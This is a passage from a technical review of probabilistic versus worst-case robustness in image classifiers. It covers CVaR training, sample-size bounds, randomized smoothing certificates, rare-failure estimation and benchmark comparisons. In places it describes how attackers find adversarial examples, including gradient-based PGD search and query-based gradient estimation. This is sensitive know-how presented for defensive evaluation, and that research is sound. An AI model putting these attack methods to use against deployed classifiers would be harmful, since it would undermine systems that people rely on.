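Raman and colleagues prove that if the loss is a Lipschitz function of p and the class has a finite VC dimension, a proper learner succeeds by minimising the training loss. A function is Lipschitz if, for some constant L, its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. The average-case loss is Lipschitz because it is p itself, and so is CVaR, which for the 0-1 loss is p/ρ capped at 1.

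For any single perturbation, the classifiers applied to perturbed inputs are no more varied than the original ones. The proof works because averaging over perturbations cannot increase this variety, and the Lipschitz function can then magnify differences by at most a factor of L.

The number of examples in their bound is proportional, up to a logarithmic factor, to the VC dimension times L². For CVaR at ρ = 0.01, L is 100 times as large as for the average, so the bound is at least 10,000 times as large. Training may need far fewer examples than this upper bound, but the theory does not guarantee that a small number is enough when the tolerance is strict.

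Averaging can also make a class learnable by removing the differences between its members. Raman and colleagues give the example of the class of classifiers that label a number x by the sign of sin(ωx), with one classifier for each frequency ω, which has infinite VC dimension. If the perturbation multiplies x by a random number between −1 and 1, each classifier with a nonzero frequency outputs plus half the time and minus half the time at every x except zero. Learning becomes easy only because these classifiers are all no better than guessing.

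Restricting the attacker to finitely many perturbations also restores proper learning, even with the jump. With K perturbations, the bound on the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of K. Digital images meet this condition, because a limit of 8/255 allows 17 whole-number changes per pixel value. For a CIFAR-10 image, log K is about 8,700, so the bound is finite but large. The same argument applies to the worst case, so it gives PRL no advantage.

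### Training strictly and testing leniently

Another way around the impossibility result is to train at a stricter tolerance than the one used for testing. Suppose the defender wants robustness at ρ = 0.02 and trains at 0.01. Between the two pass-or-fail losses, Raman and colleagues fit a ramp that is 0 up to p = 0.01, rises in a straight line, and reaches 1 at p = 0.02. For every classifier and example,

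loss at 0.02 ≤ ramp ≤ loss at 0.01

A low training loss at 0.01 implies a low ramp loss on the training data. Because the ramp is Lipschitz, the ramp loss on new data is close to that on the training data, and the loss at 0.02 is lower than the ramp loss. The learner never has to compute the ramp. With high probability, the trained classifier's error at 0.02 is at most the lowest error that any classifier in the class achieves at 0.01, plus a small margin. The bound on the number of examples is proportional to the VC dimension divided by the square of the 0.01 gap between the tolerances.

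The stricter tolerance can even be zero, in which case the trainer minimises worst-case training error. At any chosen ρ above zero, the resulting classifier's error is then nearly as low as the worst-case error of the best worst-case classifier. The guarantee holds for any fixed prior, even one the trainer doesn't know, which is useful because, as the noise experiments showed, defenders seldom know the right prior.

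This guarantee gives a low bound on PRL error only if some classifier in the class has a low worst-case error, and the bound can be well above the best achievable PRL error. In the Gaussian example, the best worst-case error is 15.9%, so the guarantee would permit a PRL error of about 16% even though 2.5% is achievable. The guarantee also assumes exact minimisation over the true maximum, while PGD only approximates that maximum from below.

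Raman and colleagues apply the same idea to the size of the perturbations. For linear classifiers, training against the worst attack in a ball of radius 3r gives a guarantee against the worst attack of radius r, and the bound on the number of examples needed grows with the square of the dimension.

### What the worst case costs in examples

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (September 2026) removed much of the statistical argument for dropping the maximum. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is the standard theory of learning from a finite sample. The paper proves that, for any perturbation sets, worst-case robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning, whether or not some classifier in the class fits the data perfectly.

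The best learner must sometimes be improper, because Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that some classes with a finite VC dimension have no proper worst-case learner. The separation for Robey and colleagues' class therefore comes from choosing the predictor in the class with the lowest training loss, and a learner that uses another procedure can avoid it. The theorem is less useful to someone training a single network by gradient descent, which is a proper method.

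For a narrower setting, *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) gives bounds for training on a worst-case surrogate loss, a convenient substitute for the 0-1 loss. These bounds also differ from those for ordinary training only in their constants.

### A penalty on the boundary

The Gaussian theorem covers only linear classifiers. Their boundaries are flat, so they can't produce the thin spikes of the wrong class that Bungert and colleagues showed PRL can ignore. If a linear classifier mislabels an input, it also mislabels at least half of the uniform perturbations around it.

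The researchers' repair starts from a way of splitting the worst-case error into two parts:

worst-case error = ordinary error + share of correctly labelled inputs within reach of the boundary

The second part acts as a penalty on the boundary. For very small perturbations it is roughly proportional to the boundary's length, or its area in higher dimensions, with more weight where the data are dense. PRL's error has no such split, because a mislabelled input may not count at all. Bungert and colleagues restore it with a softer penalty:

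repaired error = ordinary error + share of correctly labelled inputs with a failure probability above ρ

For each example, this equals the larger of the clean 0-1 loss and the PRL loss. With cross-entropy, the training loss is likewise the larger of the clean loss and CVaR.

The hard threshold is still a problem at large tolerances. An input just beside a smooth boundary has at most about half of its close neighbours on the other side, so when ρ is 1/2 or above, the penalty vanishes in the limit of small perturbations. The CVaR penalty does not vanish, because every neighbour across the boundary adds to it.

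The hard threshold is also the obstacle to proving that a best classifier exists. Bungert and colleagues give an example with two points of opposite classes whose neighbourhoods overlap. They set ρ so that each point can tolerate failure on 90% of the overlap. Almost any division of the overlap then gives zero loss, including stripes that assign about half of it to each class. As the stripes get thinner, the classifiers approach a limit that is "half plus, half minus" everywhere in the overlap, so it no longer gives definite answers there. The usual existence proof needs such a sequence to converge to a valid solution. With CVaR's concave penalty, the researchers can recover a definite classifier from the limit by cutting it at a suitable level. This step can fail with the hard threshold, though they don't show that a best classifier ever fails to exist.

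### Where the two ends of the scale lead

The repaired CVaR objective interpolates between ordinary and worst-case training. As ρ grows without limit, the boundary penalty disappears and only the ordinary error remains. The original objective tends to zero for every classifier in the same limit, so no value of ρ turns it into ordinary training.

As ρ approaches zero, the lowest achievable error approaches the lowest worst-case error. This holds for both versions under mild conditions on the prior, assuming the class contains essentially every possible classifier. Even then, the classifiers that achieve these errors need not become robust.

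Bungert and colleagues give an example with three points, a, b and c, in that order on a line. Points a and b belong to the minus class and make up 40% and 20% of the data. Point c belongs to the plus class and makes up the other 40%. An attacker can move a onto b, and the neighbourhoods of b and c overlap. The classifier with the lowest worst-case error leaves b open to attack, and its error is 20%.

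Suppose a classifier answers plus throughout c's neighbourhood and at the single point b, and minus everywhere else. In the limit of small ρ, its error is also 20%, because a random perturbation of a has zero probability of landing exactly on b. But an attacker can move a to b, which raises the worst-case error to 60%. Placing some of the prior's probability on nearby real data points fixes this. One prior that works is an equal mixture of uniform noise and the data distribution within the ball.

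### Do such mistakes occur in trained networks?

Bungert and colleagues looked for pathological points, which are images that a network labels incorrectly even though it labels most of their perturbations correctly. They took every CIFAR-10 image that a PRL-trained network got wrong, from both the training and test sets, and drew 100 perturbations of each. For the vast majority of these images, the network got all 100 perturbations wrong too. For the rest, the share it got right covered almost the whole range, including very high values, so pathological points exist but are uncommon.

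The repaired method also produced them, though it was meant to prevent them, and there was no strong sign that they were rarer. The researchers blame the small random samples used to estimate CVaR. Another likely reason is that the repair seldom changes the training step, because it matters only when the clean loss exceeds the mean loss over the worst noisy copies, and for most images the noisy copies have the higher loss.

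They also compared the two methods' accuracy, using Robey and colleagues' code with 20 draws per image and averaging over three runs. The CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, are:

| ρ in training | Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | ProbAcc(0.1) | ProbAcc(0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Original | 81.73 | 0.24 | 74.61 | 69.96 |
| 0.01 | Repaired | 80.65 | 0.15 | 73.44 | 68.80 |
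| 0.1 | Original | 88.28 | 0.19 | 82.21 | 78.28 |
| 0.1 | Repaired | 88.15 | 0.14 | 82.55 | 78.81 |
| 0.3 | Original | 89.97 | 7.20 | 85.07 | 80.87 |
| 0.3 | Repaired | 90.43 | 11.80 | 85.17 | 80.93 |
| 0.5 | Original | 90.74 | 1.99 | 85.54 | 81.57 |
| 0.5 | Repaired | 91.51 | 1.93 | 85.53 | 81.21 |

The repair barely changes clean accuracy or ProbAcc, but the choice of ρ changes both a lot. Training at ρ = 0.01 gives the lowest ProbAcc(0.01), even though the model is trained and tested at the same tolerance. The theory's count of the examples needed assumes that the learner can minimise its objective, which it evidently can't do here.

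Robey and colleagues originally reported a ProbAcc(0.01) of 88.55% for PRL after tuning ρ over values that included 1 and above. With ρ at 0.5 or below, the best figure in the table is 81.57%, slightly lower than the 82.32% they reported for PGD training. The setups may differ in other ways, but the gap between the two PRL figures makes it more likely that the published model used a ρ at which PRL reduces to plain averaging.

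### Bounds for averaged attacks

The sample-size theorems apply to a whole class of models before training begins, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound gives an upper limit on the error of the particular model that training produced. That model is a weighted vote among many classifiers, and the bound gets looser the further training moves the weights from those chosen in advance. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) gives the first general bounds of this kind for adversarial robustness. It reports bounds that are tight enough to be informative and that a learner can minimise directly during training.

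They avoid the maximum by bounding one of two averaged errors. The first is the probability that a single random perturbation fools the vote. They consider this too optimistic, so they also define a second error, the probability that at least one of n random perturbations fools the vote. For the toy input with a bad region of one in a hundred, the first error is 1% and the second, with n = 100, is 63%. If the bad region is one in a million, the second error is only 0.01% with the same n.

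Perturbed copies of one image are not independent, so a thousand images with 100 perturbations each carry less information than 100,000 separate images. To account for this, Viallard and colleagues base their proof on a version of PAC-Bayes theory designed for dependent samples. The bound applies to the average error of the individual voters, and the error of their vote can be up to twice as high.

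Neither averaged error can exceed the worst-case error, so an upper bound on either one doesn't bound the worst case. Viallard and colleagues prove that the worst-case error exceeds the single-draw error by at most the total variation distance between randomly perturbed and worst-case examples. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For a finite set of images under uniform noise it is 1, so the inequality gives no information.

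The distribution of perturbations may depend on the image and its label, so a defender can build it from a real attack algorithm instead of plain noise, and the bound then covers that attack. But the worst perturbation depends on the weights of the vote, which change during training. An attacker who searches for new perturbations against the finished model can therefore draw from a distribution that the bound does not cover.

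## What does an average-case guarantee promise against someone who searches for failures?

A report that a model fails on fewer than 1% of perturbations could mean that the failure rate under the prior is below 1%, or that a test has established this with a stated confidence. A casual reader might also take it to mean that an attacker would have trouble finding a failure. The rate can be low even if nobody has drawn enough perturbations to establish it, and an established low rate may still offer no protection against an attacker who searches for failures. In the tests of Robey and colleagues, PRL's CIFAR-10 model passed at ρ = 0.01 on 88.55% of images, but PGD found a failure on all but 0.71%.

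### What a sample can establish

Suppose the model fails on a fraction p of the perturbations of one image. The chance that n independent draws from the prior all miss the failures is (1 − p)^n. If no draw fails, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p for which that chance is below 5%. The highest failure rate left is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound needs only the model's answers, and it does not depend on the architecture or the number of pixels.

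With 100 draws and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 2.95%. One failure, which the test for ProbAcc(0.01) still allows, raises it to 4.7%, so 100 draws cannot establish ρ = 0.01 whatever the outcome. An image with a 3% failure rate has a 4.8% chance of no failures and a 14.7% chance of exactly one, so it passes that test roughly one time in five. The formula for the upper bound also gives the number of draws needed to establish a 1% tolerance, which is 299 with no failures or 473 if the tester allows one.

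The confidence applies to one image at a time. If 10,000 images all had failure rates just above the tolerance, about 500 of them would pass a 95% test by luck. Raising the confidence to 99.9% cuts that to about ten but raises the bound from 3/n to 6.9/n.

*PRoA* (Zhang et al., 2022) bounds the probability that a black-box network fails under "functional" perturbations, which transform the image instead of adding a value to each pixel.

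### Failures too rare to sample

Under the 3/n rule, certifying a failure rate of one in a billion takes three billion draws without a failure. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate such rates with multilevel splitting, a method that dates from 1951 work on particle transmission. They score each perturbation by the highest output for any wrong label minus the output for the right one, so the model fails when the score reaches zero. The algorithm approaches zero in stages:

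1. Draw 10,000 perturbations from the prior and compute their scores.
2. Find the level that the top tenth of the scores reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy by many small Metropolis steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below the level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches zero.

The moves in step 3 spread the copies out so that they resemble fresh draws from the part of the prior above the current level. Each completed stage multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1, and the last stage multiplies it by the share of perturbations that fail. No stage requires estimating a probability below one in ten. If 30% of perturbations fail after six completed stages, the estimate is 0.1^6 × 0.3, or three in ten million.

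If the model has no failures, the level never reaches zero, so the algorithm stops once its estimate of the failure probability falls below a chosen minimum. In one MNIST experiment, that minimum was e^(−250), or about 10^(−109).

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 specified properties. Ten billion random draws per property missed the eight rarest violations, while splitting found at least one violation of each of the 172 properties and reported none for the other 328. A typical run took three seconds, compared with three minutes for the random draws. But this network has only six inputs. On a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters, splitting agreed with random sampling where failures were common enough to compare, but there was nothing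 to check its results against for the rarest failures.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, decided against using splitting because it appears to lack formal high-probability guarantees. The copied samples may not have spread far enough, and the algorithm can miss a separate region of failures. Any failure it finds is real, but an estimate of zero doesn't prove that there are none. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, propose a safeguard against missed regions. Their algorithm first uses abstract interpretation, which tracks whole sets of inputs through the network, to enclose every region where a failure is possible. It then samples more heavily from the enclosed regions and corrects for the extra weight.

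### What repeated tries do

An attacker who makes k independent draws from the prior succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

At a failure rate of one in 10,000, an attacker who tries perturbations at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure in 10,000 tries and a 95% chance in 30,000. Testers use the same calculation to decide how many samples to check. If an image fails on exactly 1% of perturbations, 299 random tries have a 95% chance of finding a failure.

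A defender who expects 10,000 tries and wants to keep the attacker's total chance of success below 1% needs a failure rate of about one in a million. Certifying that rate takes three million draws without a failure. But if the system locks an attacker out after five tries, a failure rate of one in 10,000 gives the attacker a 0.05% chance of success.

Independent draws are a very inefficient attack. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each pixel value, and a flat decision boundary lies 5σ from the image, a random draw crosses the boundary about three times in ten million. An attacker drawing at random therefore needs around 2.4 million tries for an even chance of crossing it. An attacker who can compute the gradient needs one step, because the gradient points straight at the boundary. An attacker who sees only the model's scores can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel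 value at a time, which takes about 3,073 queries for a CIFAR-10 image. Real boundaries curve, so a gradient search takes more steps, but PGD usually needs only dozens.

Multilevel splitting is a search that uses scores without gradients, and an attacker could run it too. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their failure rate may be the wrong measure when there is an "explicit and effective adversary". An attacker may still reach failures in a region whose probability is below the algorithm's minimum, or even zero.

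A failed search for errors is weak evidence of safety, because a stronger search may succeed. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues' CVaR-trained CIFAR-10 model fails on only 1.3% of random perturbations of images it labels correctly. Its accuracy is 33.45% under a 20-step PGD search, but 0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack.

### When an average does protect against the worst case

If every region of failures had some minimum probability, such as one in a thousand, a failure rate below that minimum would mean there were no failures. Nobody can guarantee such a minimum for a deep network. Randomised smoothing instead builds a new classifier whose answer is an average over noise, and that average cannot change abruptly when the input changes slightly.

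The smoothed classifier g uses the original one, h, as its base:

g(x) = the label that h is most likely to return for x + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each pixel value

Suppose h returns "cat" for noisy copies of an image x except with probability p. An attacker shifts x by δ, which shifts every noisy copy by the same amount. How often can h now return something else?

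The answer depends on where the original failures are. At a point x + v, the shifted cloud is denser than the original cloud by a factor of

exp( (δ · v)/σ² − |δ|²/(2σ²) )

This factor depends only on how far v extends in the direction of δ. Among all h whose failures have total probability p, the worst therefore has its failures as far as possible in that direction, beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The argument for CVaR is similar, since the attacker there puts probability on the highest-loss perturbations first.

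Write z(p) for the level that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability p. For failures of probability p, the flat boundary lies at distance σ × z(p) from x. When the cloud moves towards it by |δ|, the remaining distance is σ × z(p) − |δ|. More than half of the noisy copies stay on the "cat" side as long as that distance is positive. So g still answers "cat" for every perturbation with

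|δ| < σ × z(p)

With σ = 0.25 and a top-class probability of 0.99, p is 0.01, z(p) is 2.33 and the certified radius is about 0.58, measured as Euclidean (L2) distance with pixel values from 0 to 1. If the attacker moves the image by 0.3, at most 13% of noisy copies get another label. This maximum rises to 37% at 0.5 and 50% at 0.58.

Earlier papers proved smaller radii for the same construction. Cohen and colleagues proved that this radius is the largest possible if the tester knows only how often h returns "cat". For any longer perturbation, some base classifier with the same probabilities would change its answer.

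As in smoothed analysis, the attacker chooses where the noise is centred before it is drawn and can't control the draw, so a tiny harmful region is of little use. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes smoothing more generally as a certificate for expectations under the distribution shift an attacker causes. In DRO terms, the ambiguity set contains Gaussian clouds with the same spread and different centres. At the edge of the certified radius in the example, the shifted cloud has a KL divergence of only 2.7 from the original, less than the 4.6 that EVaR allows at ρ = 0.01. Smoothing can cover every attack in the ball with such a small set because the model adds the noise after the attacker has chosen an attack.

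The probability p still has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100 draws to guess the top label and another 100,000 to bound its probability with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 agree, the lower bound is 0.99993, which limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ, or 0.95 in the example. Covering every change of up to 8/255 per pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image requires a radius of 1.74, so σ would have to be at least 0.46.

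### The certificate belongs to the smoothed model

None of this makes h safer. A perturbation much shorter than the certified radius may still land in one of h's small failure regions. Cohen and colleagues train the base network with ordinary Gaussian noise augmentation, and without smoothing, noise-trained networks have almost no accuracy under attack.

A system that relies on the certificate therefore has to classify many noisy copies of each image it receives and take a vote. One copy is not enough, because in the example a single noisy copy of an image that the attacker has moved by 0.5 could get the wrong label 37% of the time. A vote over 100 copies took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their procedure returns no label when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An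 attacker can cause this by moving an image to a point where two labels are nearly tied, even within the certified radius.

In some applications, the model can't be changed. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026), which extends smoothing to other kinds of predictor, gives the example of physics simulations, where the output has to match the base model's.

### How much smoothing can certify now

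Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the smoothed model labels correctly and for which it has a certificate of at least that radius. These are ImageNet results in per cent:

| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Diffusion denoising, fine-tuned | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 68 | 74 |
| 1.0 | 37 | 59 | 64 |
| 2.0 | 19 | 39 | 40 |
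| 3.0 | 12 | 22 | 29 |

Diffusion denoising passes each noisy image through a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise, before classifying it. The certificate still holds because its proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, which can therefore include the denoiser. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, observe that the denoiser misjudges some of the noise and returns distorted images. They start from random noise, take a gradient step towards noise that confuses the classifier after denoising, and fine-tune the classifier on the result. So even a certificate based on average behaviour benefits from training on adversarially chosen noise.

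The 2025 figures come from 100 test images, so the improvement at radius 2.0 amounts to one image. The gains since 2019 are far too large to be due to chance, though much of the improvement probably comes from better classifiers and denoisers. The largest radius, 3.0, is hard to certify because at most three of an image's 10,000 noisy copies can get a different label, with σ = 1 and 99.9% confidence.

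Using a single σ for all images is also a compromise, because strong noise allows large radii but lowers accuracy at small ones. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that σ can vary between images if it stays constant within the certified radius of each. They train a second smoothed model to choose σ, certify that choice, and use the smaller of the two radii. On CIFAR-10, this gives a relative improvement in certified accuracy over earlier noise-adapting methods of 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 15.7% at radius 1.0. The method needs about 60% more computation to run than standard smoothing.

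Certification is much slower than prediction. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for 50,000 images at over 1,500 GPU-hours. *RRISE* tries to replace the repeated noise draws with a surrogate that estimates the certified radius. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network around each image, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast.

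*LipNeXt* (2026) avoids sampling. It scales up, to networks with billions of parameters, a family of methods that limit how fast a network's outputs can change as the input moves. If the top output leads by m, and moving the input a distance of 1 can shrink that lead by at most L, the label cannot change within a distance of m/L. *LipNeXt* calls smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses because even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% is too high. That objection seems weaker than the one about computation, because when all draws agree, cutting the chance of error from 0.1% to one in a million only doubles the number of draws needed for the same radius.

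### What noise error says about the nearest failure

A flat boundary, the worst case in the smoothing proof, also gives a simple relation between random failures and those found by search. If a linear classifier fails on a fraction p of noisy copies of an image, its nearest failure is at distance σ × z(p), exactly the certified radius. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a 1% failure rate at σ = 0.1, which puts the nearest failure 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. This is the square-root-of-dimension gap of Fawzi and colleagues, expressed in terms of a failure rate. The same geometry let linear rules meet a 1% tolerance while withstanding attacks only 4% as large as the noise.

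Neural networks come close to the linear prediction. For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest failure. Most images fell near the line for a linear model. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, and its nearest failures were further away than its error rate under noise suggested.

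For an individual image, the nearest failure can be much closer than predicted. An ImageNet model misclassified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle, which implies a "poodle" failure at distance 0.246. PGD found one at 0.189. When PGD could aim for any wrong label, it found a failure at 0.024.

For any classifier that fails on a fraction p of noisy copies of an image, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of all the copies are within σ × z(p) of a failure. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. With a 1% failure rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of a failure. For the median distance to reach 1.0, the failure rate would have to be below 10^(−23). A model with ordinary noise error therefore cannot be very robust around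 noisy images, though the result does not cover the clean image at the centre.

So noise error can expose a bad defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had only made gradients useless to the attacker, and none did better in Gaussian noise than an undefended model. A good result in noise is much weaker evidence that a defence works, as PRL's 0.71% shows. A lack of improvement in noise does not always mean a defence has failed either, since an adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small attacks better without doing any better in noise.

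### When should a defender assume an adversary?

The clearest reason to plan for the worst case is that an attacker is searching for it. The attacker chooses perturbations that cause failures, so it hardly matters what share of all perturbations cause them.

Bad conditions are a different reason for pessimism than an attacker, because they are not chosen to make the model fail. A camera in thick fog may produce mostly unreadable images, but if the model copes with half of them, it works half of the time. Coping with half of the perturbations would be almost useless against a capable searcher. Low probability is a good reason to worry less about a failure that only chance could produce. If an attacker could produce the failure on purpose, a critic who calls it far-fetched has to show that it is hard to find.

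Designers sometimes assume an adversary without expecting one, because a solution to the hardest case also solves the easier ones. Cryptographers assume that someone intercepts every message, since a cipher that survives this will also work when nobody is listening. Assuming an adversary also means the designer doesn't have to describe the environment. This works well in cryptography because strong ciphers exist and take little computing time. For image classifiers, the worst-case solution still lowers accuracy on clean images and takes extra computing time, so generality is a weaker reason to assume an adversary.

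Other arguments for pessimism don't need an adversary. If there are a hundred independent kinds of failure, each with a probability of one in a thousand, the chance that at least one occurs is nearly 10%. A designer therefore has good reason to work through the whole list even though each item looks negligible, but an average can represent the total risk if the prior includes every item. People also tend to underestimate how badly things will go, which is a reason to test with stronger noise than expected but doesn't require assuming the worst case.

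The case for average-case guarantees is strongest when perturbations arise by chance and some risk is acceptable. Webb and colleagues consider a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. The network is unlikely to be perfect, and proving it perfect would probably be infeasible, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to use. For that decision, a failure rate that can be compared with a limit is more useful than a result of "not verified". Mangal and colleagues also consider worst-case definitions too strong for practical networks, whose inputs usually come from distributions that no adversary controls. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, discusses how failure rates could serve as evidence in a safety case for a whole system, and the difficulty of moving from a claim about the network to one about the system.

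Even without an attacker, the tolerance has to reflect how often the model runs. A camera taking 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames in an hour. If each frame independently has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in that hour is about 10%. If a single failure would be a disaster, and the chance of any failure over 10,000 hours must stay below 1%, the failure rate per frame has to be under about one in 100 billion. Certifying that rate by sampling would take more than 300 billion draws without a failure, all from a prior that matches the real noise. A worst-case proof is then attractive even when no one is attacking, because it does not depend on counting rare events.

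A worst-case proof, however, covers only the perturbation set in its statement, and an attacker can use changes outside that set. Rotating an image slightly can move it much further in L2 distance than any radius in the ImageNet table, so a certificate for small pixel changes does not cover the rotated image.

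## Does training on averages give better average-case robustness than adversarial training?

Studies disagree on whether a defender who expects random noise and no attacker should train on random noise. The CIFAR-10 results of Robey and colleagues support doing so, since their method had the highest ProbAcc at every tolerance they tested. *PRBench*, by Zhang and colleagues, reaches the opposite conclusion, because in most of its tests, networks trained against the worst perturbation resisted random ones better than networks trained to resist random ones.

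Most of the conflict comes from how the two groups count test images. The rest depends on how strong the test noise is compared with the training noise.

### The benchmark's results

The current version of *PRBench* covers 229 models, produced by 13 training methods on 10 architectures and 7 image datasets, ranging from MNIST digits to a 50-class subset of ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues estimate probabilistic robustness (PR) from 100 random draws per test image. They test at the training radius of 8/255, about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and at three larger radii. The table below shows their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 under uniform noise. All values are in per cent except those in the last column. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

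| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | PR, 0.03 | PR, 0.08 | PR, 0.10 | PR, 0.12 | ProbAcc(0.01) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.0 | 97.64 | 76.19 | 61.65 | 47.07 | 89.82 | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.0 | 99.12 | 90.92 | 82.32 | 70.48 | 94.90 | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | 0.0 | 98.67 | 87.75 | 78.62 | 68.27 | 92.56 | 61 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 97.89 | 96.59 | 94.85 | 98.01 | 30 |
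| KL-PGD | 87.55 | 44.77 | 99.63 | 97.86 | 96.54 | 94.72 | 98.14 | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 44.01 | 99.68 | 98.13 | 97.01 | 95.46 | 98.24 | 160 |

CVaR is the training objective of Robey and colleagues. KL-PGD is a variant of adversarial training that Zhang and colleagues built to separate the effect of the search from the effect of the loss. It searches for the perturbation that most changes the network's output probabilities, measured by KL divergence, then trains on the result with ordinary cross-entropy. AT-PR is adversarial training that searches for wide regions of errors.

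Adversarial training does clearly better on these figures. The six adversarial methods in the benchmark all have a ProbAcc(0.01) of about 98%, three points above uniform-noise training and more than five above CVaR. The lead grows with the noise radius, and PGD training is 24 points ahead of uniform-noise training at a radius of 0.12. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally provides probabilistic robustness "for free", while training on noise gives almost no protection against attacks. They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve probabilistic robustness. They also find that the averaging methods keep higher clean accuracy and that their performance drops less from training to test images.

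The CVaR network partly resists PGD, but it is not a real exception. Its accuracy falls from 41.79% under PGD with ten search steps to 33.45% with 20, and to zero under the Carlini–Wagner attack, while the PGD-trained network stays between 49% and 51% under all three. The most likely explanation is that the CVaR network's gradients point PGD in the wrong directions.

### Which images count

*PRBench* scores each network only on the images it labels correctly before any noise is added, so the network trained on uniform noise is tested on 9,417 images and the PGD-trained one on 8,383. The extra thousand or so images are probably harder than average, and many may lie close to a decision boundary, where noise can easily change the network's answer. Labeling hard images correctly can therefore lower a network's score.

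A classifier that labels every picture "cat" would have a perfect probabilistic robustness score at every radius but only 10% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. In a milder case from the benchmark, adversarial logit pairing (ALP), another adversarial method, has a ProbAcc(0.01) of 97.85%, three points above uniform-noise training, but a clean accuracy of only 73.98%.

Multiplying ProbAcc(0.01) by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that a network labels correctly both without noise and on at least 99% of noisy copies. The same multiplication turns probabilistic robustness at each radius into an approximate accuracy over all images. The figures below are calculations from the published table, in per cent:

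| Training | ProbAcc(0.01), all images | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.10 | Radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.2 | 92.6 | 72.3 | 58.5 | 44.6 |
| Uniform noise | 89.4 | 93.3 | 85.6 | 77.5 | 66.4 |
| CVaR | 83.2 | 88.7 | 78.9 | 70.7 | 61.4 |
| PGD | 82.2 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 81.0 | 79.5 |
| KL-PGD | 85.9 | 87.2 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 82.9 |
| AT-PR | 84.8 | 86.1 | 84.7 | 83.8 | 82.4 |

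Uniform-noise training now has the best ProbAcc(0.01), and CVaR is one point ahead of PGD. The PGD-trained network does worse than the one with no robustness training.

The conversion also works in reverse. Dividing the original ProbAcc(0.01) figures of Robey and colleagues by clean accuracy gives 97.6% for PGD training, 94.4% for their own method and 83.9% for ordinary training, so adversarial training scores highest on that measure in their experiments too. At the training radius, each group's data therefore support the other group's ranking when the other group's denominator is used.

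The product is slightly lower than the original measure because it leaves out images that the network mislabels without noise but labels correctly on 99% of noisy copies. Bungert and colleagues found that such images are uncommon, so the difference should be small.

### Is the original denominator a mistake?

Zhang and colleagues call the original denominator a potential inconsistency in Robey and colleagues' code and say they corrected it. They argue that a network deserves no credit for being "robustly wrong", which means repeating the same wrong answer under noise.

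The formula in the original paper, by Robey and colleagues, compares each noisy prediction with the true label, so an image that the network always mislabels counts as a failure. Their results fit this reading. The PGD-trained network's ProbAcc(0.01) is 82.32%, below its clean accuracy of 84.38%. If steady wrong answers had counted as successes, ProbAcc(0.01) would almost certainly have exceeded clean accuracy, because adversarially trained networks seldom change their answers under noise.

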